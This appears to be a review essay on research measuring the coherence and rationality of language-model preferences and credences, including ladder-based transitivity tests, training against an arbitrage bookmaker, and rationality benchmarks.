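In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes. They reported that a utility function could represent the choices, that the choices were transitive (a model that chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C), and that larger models were more coherent. If so, we might be able to predict how large models would behave in new situations. Andrews notes, however, that some of the goals Mazeika's team found were unappealing.

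Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They took statements from the same collection and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write variants of each, making a "ladder" of seven versions from worst to best. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They paired every version with each of 30 other statements and asked each model to choose between the two 20 times, reversing the order half the time. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement.

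On average across 16 models and settings, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The failures were therefore conflicts between a model's own choices. For example, a model might choose version 5 over version 4, but choose version 4 over some third statement more often than it chooses version 5 over that same statement.

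| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, passed 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale and that reasoning before answering matters more. They acknowledge that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The GPT-5.4 results support their claim about reasoning, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less coherent.

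The pass rates probably make the models look more erratic than they are, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not lowering the win rate, only about 61% of ladders would pass. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its win rates hardly rose from the bottom of the ladder to the top. With reasoning, it showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure of any model. GLM-4.5 Base, whose pass rate was only 10.1%, showed one in 87%. A flat result may be reasonable if the other statement is much better or worse than every version on the ladder, but it is weak evidence of well-ordered preferences.

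Ajayi and colleagues disagree with Mazeika and colleagues partly over what coherence means. Larger models' choices may fit a utility function better on a fixed list of outcomes but still be unreliable when the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that a close fit does not guarantee orderly preferences in new cases. Their evidence about scale is weaker, because GPT-5.4 is the only model family they tested at three sizes.

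### Training against a bookmaker

A numerical measure of incoherence can also be used to train a model. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes training a model against a bookmaker and penalizing the model for the bookmaker's guaranteed profits. The bookmaker may combine bets on only a few linked propositions, because testing every combination would take too long. Dragonevskiy says that a model understands some words to a certain degree if no such bookmaker can guarantee more than a small profit from the model's credences in claims that use those words. This stretches the word "understands", since a model that assigned 0.5 to every claim and its negation would pass the test for negation without knowing anything.

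Dragonevskiy also argues that learning to predict text creates incoherence. For example, a collection of texts might have two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 60% of the formal text and 40% of the casual text. A perfect predictor would then give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a user asks formally and 0.4 when a user asks casually. A bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true from the predictor at 0.40, sell it back at 0.60, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. Both predictions are correct because style is evidence of who is writing, even though a user's style is no evidence about the claim. Training on more text of the same kind would not bring the two probabilities together. The argument applies less directly to commercial chatbots, because developers train them further after they have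 learned to predict text.

To see whether the problem was real, Dragonevskiy tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and another small model, SmolLM3. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median sure loss was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. When he looked at the data again, he found larger losses on negations and between question formats. When he asked the same thing as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 for the middle one and 0.06 for the largest. The largest was coherent about capital cities but close to maximally incoherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. Some apparent incoherence came from the test itself. In a run he discarded, a Cyrillic letter labelling one option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which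 reversed the answers.

He then set new criteria and trained the smallest Qwen model. He trained a control version only to answer factual questions, and trained another on the same task with an added penalty equal to the bookmaker's best profit. In a later experiment he added a further penalty, based on the Brier score, for inaccurate credences in claims whose truth was known.

| Average result | Control, first experiment | Bookmaker only | Control, later experiment | Bookmaker and Brier penalty |
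|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss on negations | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure loss between formats | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct on facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct on chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

With the bookmaker alone, two of the four training runs produced credences that agreed with each other but did not track the truth. Some were all 0.5, and others were close to 0 or 1 regardless of the facts. With the Brier penalty added, eight of ten runs met the standard for avoiding this collapse. The Brier penalty without the bookmaker reduced the loss on negations to 0.118 but did not improve agreement between formats, so the bookmaker had an effect that training for accuracy did not.

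Dragonevskiy obtained similar results with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. He also replaced the bookmaker, which had access to all the logical relations, with a small program that had to learn which of eight offered combinations of bets were genuine. Four were genuine, and the program learned to place about 75% of its stakes on them. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed until he adjusted the settings. Before this training, that model had been almost certain of nearly everything, so its low initial sure loss was partly a result of overconfidence.

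Moving the original model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, without any training, raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. The drop is compatible with the guarantee that such a move improves the Brier score. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.20 in another. Replacing both with 0.375 improves the Brier score from about 0.84 to 0.78, but leaves neither credence above one half, so the model loses its one correct answer.

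These experiments are preliminary. Dragonevskiy worked alone, without outside peer review, kept his own record of the criteria he set in advance, and trained only models far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, the experiments show that someone can train a model to be more coherent without describing an ideal agent for it to imitate. The bookmaker needed the logical relations between a few claims, and the accuracy penalty needed some known facts.

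### Comparing a model with a rational counterpart

Other tests of rationality depend on a view of what a rational agent would do. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses answer keys, questionnaires and the solutions of games. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When the models play it once, the benchmark counts betrayal as rational. Someone who doubts game theory's account of rational choice will doubt the score, however coherent the model's choices are.

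*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) aims to separate having the wrong goals from reasoning badly in pursuit of the right ones. It defines a model's "rational value risk" as the expected utility of a rational reasoning strategy minus that of the strategy the model actually uses, so measuring this risk requires a rational strategy for comparison.

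For mathematics and programming, Qian and He assume that the counterpart always gets full marks, so the gap is the share of answers the model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has a gap of 0.042 on a set of school-level problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems, where even GPT-5.5 has a gap of 0.431. They take this to mean that reasoning becomes less rational as problems get harder. But a student who fails to solve an olympiad problem has not necessarily reasoned irrationally. Their formal definition sets a much lower standard than full marks, since it takes the best strategy over a specified range of model parameters, and that strategy might also fail on hard problems.

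Conversation has no answer key, so another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stands in for the rational counterpart. The results depend on which model judges the answers. On one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B has a gap of 0.034 when it judges for itself and 0.208 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the judge. On another set, Qwen2.5-72B, judging for itself, scores 0.002 higher than its supposedly rational counterpart. This difference is well within the margin of error, but the counterpart is still a language model and is not guaranteed to be rational.

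Part of the gap looks like poor reasoning by a bounded standard. When Qian and He took Llama-3.1-8B's most common answer to each of a set of mathematics problems, its gap fell from 0.451 with two answers per problem to 0.212 with 32. The model could therefore have done much better with a method it was able to carry out. Whether it should have used that method depends on whether the extra correct answers were worth 16 times as much computing, which we can work out without knowing how a perfect reasoner would have solved the problems.
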